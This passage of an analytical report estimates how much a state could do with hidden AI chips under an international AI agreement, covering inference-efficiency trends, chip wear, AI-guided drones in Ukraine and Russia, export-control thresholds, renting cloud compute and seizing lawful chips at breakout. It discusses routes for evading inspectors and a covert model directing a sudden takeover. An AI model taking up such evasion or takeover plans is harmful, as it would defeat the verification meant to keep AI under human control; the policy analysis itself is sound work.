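Other researchers measure how much less compute it takes to train a model of a given quality. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) cites an early result that the compute needed to match a 2012 image-recognition program fell by 97.7% in seven years, or about 1.7-fold a year. Ho, Denain and colleagues put many benchmarks on one scale in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) and estimated faster gains for recent language models, of about sixfold a year.

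A sixfold gain in training efficiency usually lets a fleet run only about 2.4 times as many copies. Model size and training text usually grow together, so a model that takes a sixth of the compute to train has about 1/√6 as many parameters and takes about 1/√6 as much compute to run.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* combines four estimates into a central figure of 2.5-fold a year, with a range from 1.5 to 7.5. It gives half the weight to the threefold gain that Gundlach and colleagues found for inference, and the rest to three studies of training. Applying the square-root rule to the training studies would lower the central figure to about 2.1, while Roodman's data would raise it. So 1.5, 2.5 and 7.5 serve reasonably well as slow, middle and fast rates.

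### Last year's frontier on one graphics card

One of Epoch AI's measurements doesn't use prices. It holds the hardware roughly constant, which is close to a hidden fleet's situation. In August 2025, Epoch AI compared leading models with open models small enough to run on one Nvidia RTX 5090, a top gaming card that cost under $2,500. The small models matched the leading models of 6 to 12 months earlier. LG's 32-billion-parameter EXAONE 4.0 scored 74% on GPQA Diamond in July 2025, one percentage point below OpenAI's o1 from December 2024.

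Researchers at Tsinghua University describe the same trend as the "densing law". They measure a model's density by dividing the number of parameters a reference model would need to match its score by the number the model actually has. For the best open models, this ratio has doubled about every three and a half months, which would mean an elevenfold gain a year.

These results matter most for the small fleet. Sixteen old H100s may not be able to load the largest models of 2026, but each has more than twice the memory of an RTX 5090. If the lag still holds, within about a year they could run models that match today's frontier on benchmarks.

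However, a small model can match a larger model's benchmark score more easily than its overall ability. Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small models to particular tests, so the real lag may be longer. Many of the small models in the comparison also reason at length before they answer. They need much less memory than larger models, but they save less computation because they write more tokens. This difference may partly explain why the densing law gives a faster rate than the pooled estimate.

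### Who pays for the smaller model

Developers make small models good partly by training them on far more text than their size would normally justify. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, training text per active parameter in such models has grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate that cutting inference compute tenfold this way takes 10 to 100 times as much training compute. The medium fleet needs most of a year for a training run of about 10²⁶ operations, so a run 10 to 100 times as large would take it between 9 and 90 years.

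Distillation takes much less compute. Suppose a state has its large covert model write 100 billion tokens of worked examples, then trains a published model with 30 billion active parameters on them. The 100 billion figure is a guess at what a good copy needs. The medium fleet's 1,000 agents would take about a month to write the examples. Running at 35% of top speed, the fleet could then finish the training in under two hours. The copy would probably do well on the subjects in the examples and worse on everything else, which may be acceptable to a state that wants a specialist in a field such as industrial control systems.

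### The medium fleet after three years

If efficiency improves by a factor g each year and a share w of the chips wears out,

agents after t years = agents today × (g × (1 − w))ᵗ.

*GATE* puts w at 30% a year. The table starts from the pessimistic estimate of 1,000 agents running on old chips, each as good as today's frontier models, and holds that quality fixed.

| | Today | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years |
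|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working chips | 10,000 | 7,000 | 4,900 | 3,400 |
| Agents, slow rate (1.5) | 1,000 | 1,050 | 1,100 | 1,160 |
| Agents, middle rate (2.5) | 1,000 | 1,800 | 3,100 | 5,400 |
| Agents, fast rate (7.5) | 1,000 | 5,300 | 28,000 | 140,000 |

At the slow rate, wear cancels nearly all the progress. At the middle rate, the fleet could run the 4,200 agents needed to keep light watch on 100,000 foreign networks after about two and a half years, and it would match what the large fleet can do today after seven. At the fast rate, it would reach that level in less than two and a half years, and a limit on hidden chips would delay this only briefly. A medium fleet of new chips starts with about 20,000 agents of this quality, and the same factors apply.

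The assumed failure rate may be too high for newer chips, and it makes a large difference when inference cost falls at the slow or middle rate. If only 10% of chips failed each year, the fleet would run 2,500 agents after three years at the slow rate and 11,000 at the middle rate.

A covert program would also find hardware failures harder to deal with than a company would. It can't send chips back to Nvidia, though it can strip dead servers for parts. It could keep spare chips switched off, but it would then run fewer agents. When a model is spread over eight chips, one failure stops all eight until a technician rearranges them.

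If 30% of its chips wear out each year, the small fleet shrinks from 16 chips to about 11 after one year, 8 after two, and 5 or 6 after three. Kimi K2.6 needs seven H100s to hold its weights, so after three years the state could no longer load it. The state would then need one of the smaller models that had caught up with K2.6.

Old chips may also gain less from new software than the market as a whole. Engineers write most of it for the newest hardware, and some savings depend on features that older chips lack. For example, an H100 can save memory by storing weights in 4 bits, but it has no fast 4-bit arithmetic.

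### The best models use more computing each year

The table holds quality fixed at today's level, but a state that always wants the best model faces rising costs. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the record-holding model on a benchmark rises 3- to 18-fold a year, because the models are bigger and reason for longer. The range is rough because they had only five to seven record holders per benchmark. Even if the cost only triples each year, with the same wear, the medium fleet's task output would fall from the equivalent of 1,000 agents to about 230 after one year and 13 after three.

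Progress depends on this extra spending more in some subjects than in others. On science questions, scores rose only about half as fast at constant cost. In mathematics and software engineering, the record scores rose only 12 to 14% faster than they would have at constant cost. A state that mainly wants a model that is better at programming or hacking may therefore not need to spend much more on each task.

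Users also tend to use up the savings by running more inference. Zhu found that the price of a completed task stopped falling because reasoning models increased the number of tokens per task faster than token prices dropped. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at public prices, was recently doubling about every month. A state with a fixed fleet of chips can't increase its use at that rate.

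### Rivals improve too

Suppose the covert program obtains every new method as soon as its rivals do. Software gains then cancel out in any comparison between them, and only the chips matter. The world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, as Li estimates, while its arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold. If the 4.6-fold pace continued,

hidden fleet's share of world capacity = today's share × (0.7 ÷ 4.6)ᵗ.

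The share would fall to 15% of its starting value after one year and to about 0.4% after three. With the slower growth of 2.6-fold, 2% would remain after three years. An agreement that limited chip production would slow the decline. Without one, there is little sign that the decline will stop. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

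A state can escape part of this by replacing its chips. NVIDIA says its GB300 racks run up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as servers with H200s. That is the vendor's best case, but a 20-fold gain equals more than three years of software progress at the middle rate. A single successful resupply could therefore do more to expand a hidden fleet's capacity than all the software improvements the state takes from published research.

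A covert model's quality also goes out of date quickly. In mid-September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led Epoch AI's capabilities index with 166 points, and by November the record was 174. Epoch AI found in May that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of 8 points, or four months, since January. A covert model that matched the best model in September would therefore have been as far behind by November as the best open-weight models typically are.

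### Does a secret project share in the gains?

Many gains do seem to spread. Open-weight models usually match the quality of leading companies' models within months, and much of the software for serving models is free. The lag is longer for hacking ability, at six to seven months by Epoch AI's October estimate. At the middle rate of progress, a six-month delay leaves a state with about 1.6 times fewer agents at any given time, a modest loss.

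However, this evidence comes from a world without an agreement. Governments that restrict the training of powerful models would presumably restrict their publication too, so a state could no longer download a smaller equivalent of its covert model. It would have to train one itself, using published methods if the agreement required developers to share them.

Some methods also work much better at large scale. One of the studies in the pooled estimate retrained old designs with and without later innovations. Of the 6,930-fold gain in training efficiency from 2012 to 2023, it attributed a factor of 2,700 to changes whose benefit depends on scale, leaving a factor of only 2.6 for all other changes. If that pattern holds, a small project gains less than a large one from reading the same papers. This result supports the reader of *AI 2040* who expected most algorithmic progress to depend on scale,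 but the study concerns training and is weak evidence about serving software.

Secrecy also makes efficiency gains harder to achieve. Companies learn how to serve a model efficiently by running it for millions of customers and hiring engineers from one another. A covert program has a few cleared staff, who have to adapt public software to a secret model. If it captured only half a year's progress each year, the middle rate would fall from 2.5 to about 1.6, close to the slow row of the table.

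### Which uses need the frontier

Cheaper inference helps most when the model quality a state needs depends only on the task. A model that can translate an intercepted call today can still do it in three years, whatever models other countries have by then. When the state competes against someone else's model, the quality it needs keeps rising, so cheaper inference helps less.

| Use | What sets the required quality | What the state gains from cheaper inference |
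|---|---|---|
| Translating calls, sorting stolen files | The task | More output every year |
| Office and engineering work | The task, until foreign firms compete | More output, but others get the same savings |
| Designing a known type of weapon | Physics and the factory | A faster or cheaper design, once |
| Entering poorly defended networks | The defenders' old software | More networks |
| Finding new flaws, staying in well-defended networks | The defenders' models | Little, unless the model also improves |
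| Breaking a cipher before others do | Rivals' models and the date of the upgrade | More attempts, but a shorter period of use |
| AI research | Rivals' research | Little relative gain |
| War plans and negotiation | The opponent's advisers | More options to compare |

Some uses move from one group to the other. In early 2026, turning a known browser flaw into a working attack was at the frontier of what AI models could do. Epoch AI reports that by October the open-weight model GLM 5.3 could build working attacks, for about $1,000 each, from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. This ability is still useful to a state, but the state no longer needs a covert model for it.

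As inference gets cheaper, a state's hidden chips can do more work on many fixed tasks, but secrecy becomes less necessary because a permitted model can soon do the same work. The exceptions are abilities that an agreement keeps out of every lawful model, such as detailed help with biological weapons. The state would keep its advantage in these abilities for as long as the ban held, and would need fewer chips each year to use them.

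## Does military AI on small embedded chips escape the limit?

The estimates so far assume that a state runs its covert model on data-center chips, which it has to hide. A drone carries its own small computer, which doesn't need to be hidden. If a state could use a covert model to improve the software on a million drones, it would get far more out of a small number of hidden data-center chips than the number of agents they can run suggests.

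### What fits on a weapon

An embedded computer is one built into a machine such as a drone or a car. On a drone, its main AI task is vision. A detection network marks the vehicles or people in each camera image, and tracking software follows one of them from image to image while the drone steers toward it. Where the enemy jams satellite navigation, software can also estimate the drone's position from images of the ground below. Jamming also cuts drones off from distant servers, so the computing has to happen on board. A larger field computer, in a vehicle or command post, can run a small language model to translate or summarize reports.

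Several of the drones described below use modules from Nvidia's Jetson line, which the company sells for robots and cameras. The table compares three Jetson modules, two Orins and a Thor, with an H100, using specifications from Nvidia's *Jetson Modules* and the company's sales pages. The modules' advertised speeds assume that the chip can skip half the multiplications, so the table halves them. It halves Thor's speed again because the advertised figure is for 4-bit numbers.

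| Computer | Memory | 8-bit operations a second | H100e | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jetson Orin Nano 4GB | 4 GB | 20 trillion | 0.01 | 5 to 15 watts |
| Jetson AGX Orin | 64 GB | 140 trillion | 0.07 | About 60 watts |
| Jetson Thor | 128 GB | 520 trillion | 0.26 | 40 to 130 watts |
| H100, with its share of the server | 80 GB | 2,000 trillion | 1 | 1,300 watts |

If half the memory is free for weights, and each parameter takes half a byte, a module can hold about a billion parameters per gigabyte of total memory. That is 4 billion on the smallest module and 128 billion on Thor. Kimi K2.6, with 1 trillion, would need eight Thors.

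Speed is a tighter limit than memory. NVIDIA gives Thor's memory bandwidth as 273 gigabytes a second, while a GB200 can fetch about 8,000. For one running copy,

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes of active weights.

A model with 32 billion active parameters takes up 16 gigabytes, so Thor could generate at most 17 tokens a second with it, about half the speed of a standard agent. With a 4-billion-parameter model, Thor could generate at most 137 tokens a second.

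Vision takes much less computing power. A detection network about the size of the smaller versions of YOLOv5, a free program for spotting objects, might have 10 million parameters and need 20 billion operations per image. At 30 images a second, it would need 600 billion operations a second, or 3% of what the smallest Jetson in the table can do. According to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, predictable, specific tasks such as homing and target locking need little processing power or memory.

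### Machine guidance in Ukraine

The best public figures on how much this helps come from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank that interviewed Ukrainian officials and drone makers. According to CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that reach their target from 10–20% to 70–80%, so an attack takes one or two drones instead of eight or nine. One company's module, the size of a bar of soap, locks onto a target from a kilometer away and keeps steering if the radio link fails.

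These numbers explain why armies pay for the extra chip. Taking the middle of each range, a guidance module lowers the cost of a hit if

(drone + module) ÷ 0.75 < drone ÷ 0.15,

which is true whenever the module costs less than four times as much as the drone. The rates come from people who build or use the systems, and a hit means landing within a "reasonable radius" of the target, so the real gain may be smaller.

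In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-guided drones, about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million it built that year. Breaking Defense (2025) reported an estimate that the military wanted AI guidance on at least half of the drones it bought in 2025, about a million. It is unclear whether Ukraine got that many, but Trench Art reports that short-range drones began getting AI targeting on a large scale that year and that medium-range ones followed in 2026.

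Russia has taken a similar course. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026) describes the Molniya, a foam and plywood drone that volunteers first built in garages. The basic version reportedly cost about $300, and one with better optics and a satellite link costs about $5,000. Once an operator picks a target, simple vision software can finish the attack without a radio link. The software follows a moving shape that stands out from the background and doesn't have to identify it. In September 2025, Russia launched about 2,200 Molniya-2s and 400 Lancets, comparable weapons that cost around $50,000 each.

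Another Russian drone, the V2U, appears to choose its own targets. It carries a Jetson Orin module and reportedly runs YOLOv5. The V2Us that Ukraine recovered in the summer of 2025 contained modems, but those from October and November had no means of communication. Bondar concludes that Russia has probably fielded a fully autonomous weapon. But CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, which she co-wrote later in 2026, says that no one has yet fielded true autonomy from start to finish, and that the V2U is the closest anyone has come to it.

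An attack on July 6, 2026, shows how limited such systems still are. A Russian drone aimed at a gas station in Zaporizhzhia chose its final target by itself, and the explosion killed three people. The Insider reports that the drone's model had apparently learned to recognize propane tanks, but that the drone failed to steer around a nearby building and never reached the tanks.

Bondar also examined a Ukrainian database of parts from Russian weapons and found 705 drone components that could support AI, including 465 processors. American companies designed or made 57% of the processors, and Chinese companies accounted for less than 9% of all 705 components. The count includes any processor that could in theory run AI software, so it doesn't measure how many of the drones used AI.

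### What the Chinese military has tried to buy

Procurement records from China mostly concern larger machines. McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* draws on thousands of AI-related notices that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) published over three years. In May 2025, a PLA laboratory asked for sixteen H100s, the same number as in the small fleet. It wanted to use a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model in research that probably concerned how objects appear to radar and heat sensors.

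At half a byte per parameter, the larger of those models needs 35 gigabytes of memory. It would fit on a single H100 or on a Thor in a truck. On the Thor, it could generate about eight tokens a second. The laboratory may have wanted the other chips for speed, for training, or for simulations unrelated to language models.

Other notices were for a DeepSeek model to help command groups of unmanned vehicles, and for a server with Nvidia H20 chips to run simulations. McFaul and Bresnick count hundreds of requests for advanced American-designed hardware between 2023 and 2026. A request doesn't prove delivery, and they say the records can't show how many such chips the PLA uses. The secret programs that would matter most to an inspector probably never appear in public notices.

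Universities are another channel. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. Some buyers have ties to the defense industry, but the stated purposes were civilian, such as hospital software.

Software for small chips is usually developed on large ones. Strider and SCSP's *China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025), co-written by a company that sells intelligence on such matters, describes a data center in Chengdu that advertises drone development among its services for the PLA. Limits on data-center chips can slow that work, but they don't affect a model already on the drone.

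### Why chip limits miss this hardware

Agreements and export rules on AI chips usually start from a performance threshold. The main American rule, as set out in the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), scores a chip by multiplying its speed in trillions of operations a second by the number of bits in each number. The rule controls any chip that scores 4,800 or more, and it sets lower thresholds for chips made for data centers. By the figures in the table, an H100 scores about 16,000, a Thor 4,100, an AGX Orin 1,100 and the smallest Orin 160. All three Jetsons fall below the general threshold, and none is a data-center product.

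A lower threshold would cover many civilian products. Phones, cars, security cameras and factory robots all need such processors, and manufacturers make them by the tens of millions. The United States and its allies have tried to keep even ordinary electronics from Russia since 2022, with limited success. According to Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026), the drone in the Zaporizhzhia attack used an Nvidia minicomputer that isn't sold in Russia but is available from resellers.

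Counting H100-equivalents would not help much either. A million drones, each carrying the smallest Jetson, would together have the arithmetic speed of 10,000 H100s, the size of the medium fleet. But the drones couldn't pool that capacity, and most would fly only once.

A state could instead buy embedded modules and connect them in a warehouse to run the covert model. Eight Thors could hold Kimi K2.6. If each ran its own part of the model in turn, one copy would generate at most 17 tokens a second, and sending data between the modules would slow it further. Matching the arithmetic speed of the medium fleet would take nearly 39,000 Thors. An order that size would be easier to notice than a drone maker's purchases, though a state could spread it over many buyers.

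### Small models from a large one

A covert model can improve weapons whose onboard chips are far too small to run it. It can label the images used to train a detection network, create simulated battle scenes, write the guidance software, or generate outputs used to train a smaller model to imitate it (distillation).

None of this takes many hidden chips. Suppose the covert model labels 100,000 images, reading 1,000 tokens and writing 100 for each. One standard agent would write those 10 million tokens in less than four days. Training the detection network means going through the images perhaps 300 times, at about 60 billion operations per image, or 1.8 × 10¹⁸ operations. One H100 running at 35% of its top speed would finish in an hour and a half. Small networks run inefficiently on large chips, but even at a tenth of that speed the job would take 14 hours.

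The state could then copy the result to every drone it owns, and

extra hits = number of drones × increase in hit rate.

The strongest case that embedded AI escapes the limit is that the small fleet of chips would only have to develop a better network once, and the drones' own chips would do all the inference afterwards. If that network raised the hit rate of a million drones by five percentage points, it would produce 50,000 more hits.

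But the five points are an assumption, and only the gain beyond what a lawful model could have achieved counts. Ukraine and Russia built their guidance systems from open-source software and their own footage, without a secret frontier model. Where the hit rate is already 70 to 80%, it can rise by at most 20 to 30 points, and some of the remaining misses must be due to weather, interception and faulty parts. Better vision also does little for a drone that air defenses shoot down. CSIS's *Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia’s Drone Strikes* estimates that under 10% of Shaheds, long-range drones that cost about $35,000 each, hit their targets.

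Good data may be scarcer than good models. Ukraine's defense ministry relied on volunteers and companies to label its military images, and its developers found that small networks trained for one kind of footage were much more accurate than one comprehensive network. When a new type of drone appears, the team behind Zvook, a network of microphones that detects aircraft, needs about a week to collect enough recordings to train its system to recognize the sound. A covert model could simulate some of the missing data, but not the sound of a new enemy drone for which it has no recordings.

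Russia's Mushtra-E is a system for retraining drone vision at air bases and in the field. It retrains the network on recent footage from a unit's own drones and sends it back. Its existence suggests that small models go out of date as the enemy changes its camouflage and decoys, so a state would have to repeat the hidden work. Even so, at a few agent-days per update, a medium fleet of agents could keep hundreds of types of drones up to date.

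A covert model might matter more for capabilities that nobody has managed to build. Ukrainian companies had only experimented on a small scale with true swarms, in which drones share information and adapt together. Kronshtadt, a Russian manufacturer, has promoted swarms since 2021, but Bondar found no evidence that it ever fielded one. If a covert model wrote swarm software that worked on cheap modules, its owner would have a real lead. But the software would need test flights, and an enemy could recover a crashed drone and study it. Ukrainian companies encrypt their software because an enemy can copy hardware designs in only weeks.

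### Planning and command need larger machines

A drone that can hit a tank still relies on people and larger computers to determine which tank matters most and whether friendly troops are nearby. CSIS estimates that drones carry out about 80% of strike missions on both sides in Ukraine, and that a typical mission with a single small drone needs three to six people. Ukraine coordinates its drones through Delta, a system that combines video, satellite images and reports on a shared digital map.

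Delta's video service already limits automated analysis mostly to blurred or high-altitude footage, because the computing is expensive and people can read clearer footage themselves. Suppose a command center analyzes 1,000 live video feeds with a network that needs 100 times as much computing as the one on a drone. It would need 6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, or about 100 H100s running at 30% of their top speed. The small fleet couldn't do this, but the medium fleet could with 1% of its chips.

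Planning with the covert model itself takes much more compute. If each of 1,000 units had one agent to read its reports and propose missions, the agents would use the whole medium fleet under the pessimistic figures, or about 5% of it with new chips. The small fleet could support one or two units. A state that wants its best model to help run a war every day therefore faces the same compute limit as one that wants it to watch 1,000 foreign networks.

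A state may not need the covert model for military AI on embedded chips. In its notices, the PLA asks for DeepSeek models that anyone can download, and Russia builds its military applications on open-weight models such as Llama and Qwen. A distilled specialist model with 30 billion active parameters could also run in the field, at up to 18 tokens a second on a Thor. That would be enough to summarize reports when jamming cuts a unit off from headquarters. A small copy is likely to do worse at planning a whole front, which is harder.

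### Limits on the weapons themselves

Since inspectors can't usefully count embedded chips, states could agree to limit the weapons that carry them. They could cap the number of long-range drones, ban those that choose their own targets, or require a working link to an operator.

Caps work best for large weapons, because a missile or a bomber needs a factory and a launch site. Cheap drones are much harder to count. In October 2025, Russia fired about 5,300 Shahed-type drones at Ukrainian cities, nearly 24 for every missile it fired. Drones like the early Molniya can be built in a garage, and the same airframe can carry a camera, supplies or a bomb. Engineers turned the V2U into a reconnaissance drone by replacing its warhead with batteries and adding a parachute.

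A ban on autonomous weapons has to define them. The US Defense Department's directive defines them by function, as weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. An inspector can't see from the outside whether a weapon can do this. Ukrainian analysts could tell that later V2U drones had no operator because they had no modem, but a state could defeat that check by installing a modem and never using it. The Molniya is an even harder case because it has a link and an operator but finishes the attack alone if the link fails.

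Inspectors could pick drones at random from a warehouse, jam their links on a test range and watch what the drones do. That would test only the software installed that day, and the owner could load a different version an hour later. Inspectors would learn more from reading the code, but they would also learn how to jam or deceive the weapon, so few armies would allow it.

The definition may also be too narrow. In *Defining Autonomy*, Bondar and Mande argue that it should cover command software that picks targets and directs weapons, because the decision to strike is increasingly made there. The White House ordered an update of the directive in June 2026. Under a wider definition, inspectors would again look for larger computers, which are easier to find than the chips on drones. But many of these computers would be in military headquarters, which no government wants to open to inspectors.

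Governments also disagree about whether to have limits. China has repeatedly called for international limits on fully autonomous weapons, while Russian officials want as few limits as possible. A draft Russian law on AI exempts defense.

Wrecked weapons are the most reliable evidence so far. Ukraine's database lists more than 5,350 electronic parts from Russian weapons, and recovered software has shown what some drones can do. But this kind of inspection begins only after a war has started. A wreck would also be unlikely to reveal a covert model, because a small detection network looks much the same whether a forbidden model, a permitted one or human volunteers labeled its training images.

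## Does a large lawful AI fleet weaken or strengthen a covert model?

A covert model's value depends partly on what AI everyone else is allowed to run. If defenders have millions of lawful agents patching their software, a hidden program with 1,000 agents will find few flaws left to exploit. If an agreement has taken those agents away, the same program may have the best hackers in the world. In July 2026, readers of *AI 2040* and the people who wrote it argued over which situation is safer.

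### Plan A and Plan S

Under Plan A, the deal that *AI 2040* recommends, lawful AI grows enormously but stays in monitored data centers. Astral Codex Ten describes millions to billions of AIs as capable as top human geniuses, with a capability limit that the US and China raise together. A critic of the AI Futures Project's plan reports that it caps ordinary monitored inference at 100 billion H100-equivalents (H100e), 500 times the capacity of all the AI chips in the scenario at the start of 2029.

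Under Plan S, governments halt the development of stronger AI, perhaps for decades. One reader proposed a stricter version in which the US, China and their allies would destroy many of the existing chips, the factories that make them and the lithography machines those factories need. The reader thought the industry would take 10 to 20 years to recover, so the race could not restart at once if the agreement failed.

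Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in the AI Futures Project's discussion thread that Plan S might be as good as Plan A or better, but that hidden chips would matter more under it. He thought a covert project with 100,000 hidden chips would give a state little strategic advantage under Plan A but might give it more under Plan S. He imagined a scenario in 2040 in which talks on restarting AI are going nowhere. The hidden project has improved its algorithms by a factor of 10 to 100 since 2030 and is a few years from automating AI research. Kokotajlo didn't think it was obvious how this would turn out.

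### The hidden share of the world's inference

The table compares hidden fleets with the chips that run lawful models. About half of the scenario's 200 million H100e in 2029 are used for AI research, which leaves roughly 100 million for lawful inference. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, an essay by Tom Davidson, says the total grows about 100-fold by 2033. Nobody has published comparable figures for Plan S, so the last two rows are guesses.

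The last column shows how many standard agents a state could run if it seized 1% of the lawful inference chips. This assumes two agents per H100e, the rate given earlier for new, busy chips running a model ten times as demanding as Kimi K2.6.

| World | Lawful inference (H100e) | 10,000 hidden | 100,000 hidden | 500,000 hidden | Agents on a seized 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A, 2029 | 100 million | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 2 million |
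| Plan A, 2033 | 10 billion | 0.0001% | 0.001% | 0.005% | 200 million |
| Plan A, at the cap | 100 billion | 0.00001% | 0.0001% | 0.0005% | 2 billion |
| Plan S, mild | 10 million | 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 200,000 |
| Plan S, strict | 1 million | 1% | 10% | 50% | 20,000 |

Kokotajlo's 100,000 hidden chips would supply 1/100,000 as much inference as the lawful fleet under Plan A in 2033, and a tenth as much under a strict Plan S. That supports his view for contests between states. But the chips run the same number of agents under either plan, between 10,000 and 200,000 at the rates given earlier, so they would translate no more intercepted calls and do no more office work under Plan S. The cheating state benefits from other states' lack of compute in hacking, code-breaking and AI research, where rivals' agents would otherwise compete with its own. Even in hacking the gain is limited, because a society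 that relies on fewer computers has fewer targets.

The reader who proposed destroying the factories also pointed out that most chips fail after about five years. At the 30% annual failure rate in *GATE*, 100,000 hidden chips would shrink to about 2,800 in ten years. At 10% a year, about 35,000 would be left. At the 30% rate, the covert project would end the decade weaker than it started if algorithms improved tenfold, but stronger if they improved a hundredfold. If no factory replaced them, lawful chips would wear out too, so the hidden share of all chips would not necessarily fall. Under Plan A that share falls quickly, because nearly all new chips are lawful.

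A covert model's advantage also depends on how good the lawful models are. Under a long shutdown, a stolen copy of a 2029 model might be better than anything a government may legally use. To have a better model than everyone else under Plan A, the covert project has to exceed the capability limit on lawful models.

In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo adds that anyone worried about small hidden fleets should worry even more about large open ones. If 100,000 hidden chips could produce superintelligence in two years, the leading companies could probably do it in a few months. Under Plan A, the lawful fleet's size offers some protection, because governments that discovered a fast covert project could let lawful developers speed up, whereas after a strict shutdown few chips would be available for this.

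### Building an industry in plain sight

The reader was less afraid of covert projects than Kokotajlo was. The reader thought that if countries were willing to destroy their own chip factories, the US and China would probably both be too frightened of AI to attempt a covert project, and nobody else could hide 100,000 chips. The reader also put the chance that spies would uncover a project at over 70%, and thought other countries would then very likely bomb it.

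The reader's main argument concerned what happens once the secret model exists. Unless the model could build invincible weapons in a basement, its owner would need robots, factories, drones and more chips. Other countries would notice anyone building these in a world where advanced computing and robotics are rare, but under Plan A they already exist. A covert model could plan how to move a few percent of the lawful chips out of reach of a rival's bombs, then run on those chips and direct the robots and drones. On this view, Plan A is more vulnerable to a covert model than a world where such technology is rare.

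Another commenter doubted that fear would prevent cheating, because the US and China could each still gain power from an AI somewhat stronger than the agreement allowed. The commenter argued that if they thought AI was very dangerous, they would set a lower ceiling and then cheat by exceeding it. The reader replied that countries sometimes keep their commitments even when cheating would benefit them.

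The argument about industry is convincing for a state that wants a robot army, but many uses of a covert model need no new industry. For example, a state that has broken a rival's cipher can read its messages without building anything new. The US and China would also keep their ordinary armies and arms factories under Plan S, and a covert model could improve a missile those factories already make. Kokotajlo's worry therefore holds for discoveries and espionage, while the reader's reply mostly addresses the fear of a sudden takeover.

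### Fuel for a collapse

Davidson objects that if Plan A's agreement fails, the lawful chips could make an intelligence explosion much faster. He compares them to dry wooden structures that a city builds to study a fire outside its gates. Plan A holds back software while the number of chips grows about 100-fold between 2030 and 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. If each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion five times faster, one that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 (25 times faster) and less than a day in 2040 (about 600 times faster).

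Those speeds are probably too high. The rule comes from a judgment about a tenfold difference in compute, but Davidson applies it to a 10,000-fold difference. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* pointed out that some steps take a fixed amount of time. If a trial needs a week to produce results, extra chips allow more trials in that week but do not produce results sooner. Still, a tenth of Davidson's speedup for 2040 would compress a year into about six days.

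AI capability depends on algorithms as well as chips. The algorithms published under Plan A would include some that governments had banned as too dangerous. A state that openly broke the agreement could use all the banned methods at once, on any chips it controlled. A covert project could use them earlier, as far as its chips allowed.

Davidson leans toward starting with the opposite policy, freezing the number of chips and letting software improve slowly. That would leave less fuel for a collapse, but it would help a covert project in the meantime, because the hidden share of inference would stay near its 2029 level instead of falling 100-fold by 2033, and the project could copy some of the better software. He suggests favoring algorithms that work only at large scale, and designing lawful software and chips together so that the software runs badly on other chips.

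Kokotajlo called this a very reasonable alternative. He still preferred Plan A because governments can't uninvent an algorithm the way they can destroy a data center, and because safer AI designs may need ten times as much compute. More lawful chips make a hidden fleet less important while the agreement lasts, but they also give the hidden fleet's owner more chips to seize when the agreement ends.

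### Renting instead of hiding

A state can rent other people's chips, so it doesn't have to break an agreement openly to use them. A customer who rents whole servers can normally load any model onto them. The chips sit in a known data center, and only the customer's identity and purpose are secret.

China already rents enough compute to matter here. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimates that Chinese companies have access to between 670,000 and 9 million H100 equivalents (H100e) through cloud services. The upper figure is everything available for commercial rent, which King calculated by taking the roughly 20 million H100e sold between 2022 and 2025 and subtracting sales to China, to companies that don't rent chips out, and to frontier laboratories. The lower figure comes from reported deals, and King thinks the true number is probably close to it.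 A separate simulation by ChinaTalk gave about 1 million.

Even 670,000 is more than the large hidden fleet and about equal to Epoch AI's median estimate for chips smuggled into China. Plenty of compute is left to rent. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* estimates that 16 million H100e were running at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used fewer than 4 million. American rules prohibit sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China and reportedly limit each buyer to 75,000 of the older H200s, but they don't limit how many chips, including Blackwells, a Chinese customer may rent.

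Assuming a price of $2 an hour for each H100, a state could rent the equivalent of the medium fleet for a month for about $14 million. Renting carries different risks from smuggling. The cloud company could copy the secret weights, close the account or tell its government, and a large customer with no visible business would attract questions. A state could reduce that last risk by spreading the work over many front companies.

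Plan A would make it harder to run a covert model on rented chips, because inspectors could check what tenants run. The critic reports that the plan caps consumer inference with no stored records at 100,000 H100e worldwide. A state that somehow used all of that capacity could run about 200,000 agents. Kokotajlo replied that the plan would still work if a much larger share of inference were private. A larger private share would protect ordinary users better, but it would also give a covert tenant more capacity to use unless inspectors could identify a model without reading its conversations. Under Plan S, few chips would be available to rent.

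Malware could also take over other people's machines, but most of these are too small and too scattered to run a frontier model well.

### Seizing lawful chips at breakout

A state that breaks out no longer needs to hide its chips from inspectors. If it can load its covert model onto lawful chips, it needs to control them only briefly. The table shows how long 1% of the lawful inference fleet would take to do a year of a hidden fleet's work. It uses the pessimistic figures of 1,000 agents for the medium fleet and 50,000 for the large one.

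| A year's work by | Plan A, 2029 | Plan A, 2033 | Plan S, strict |
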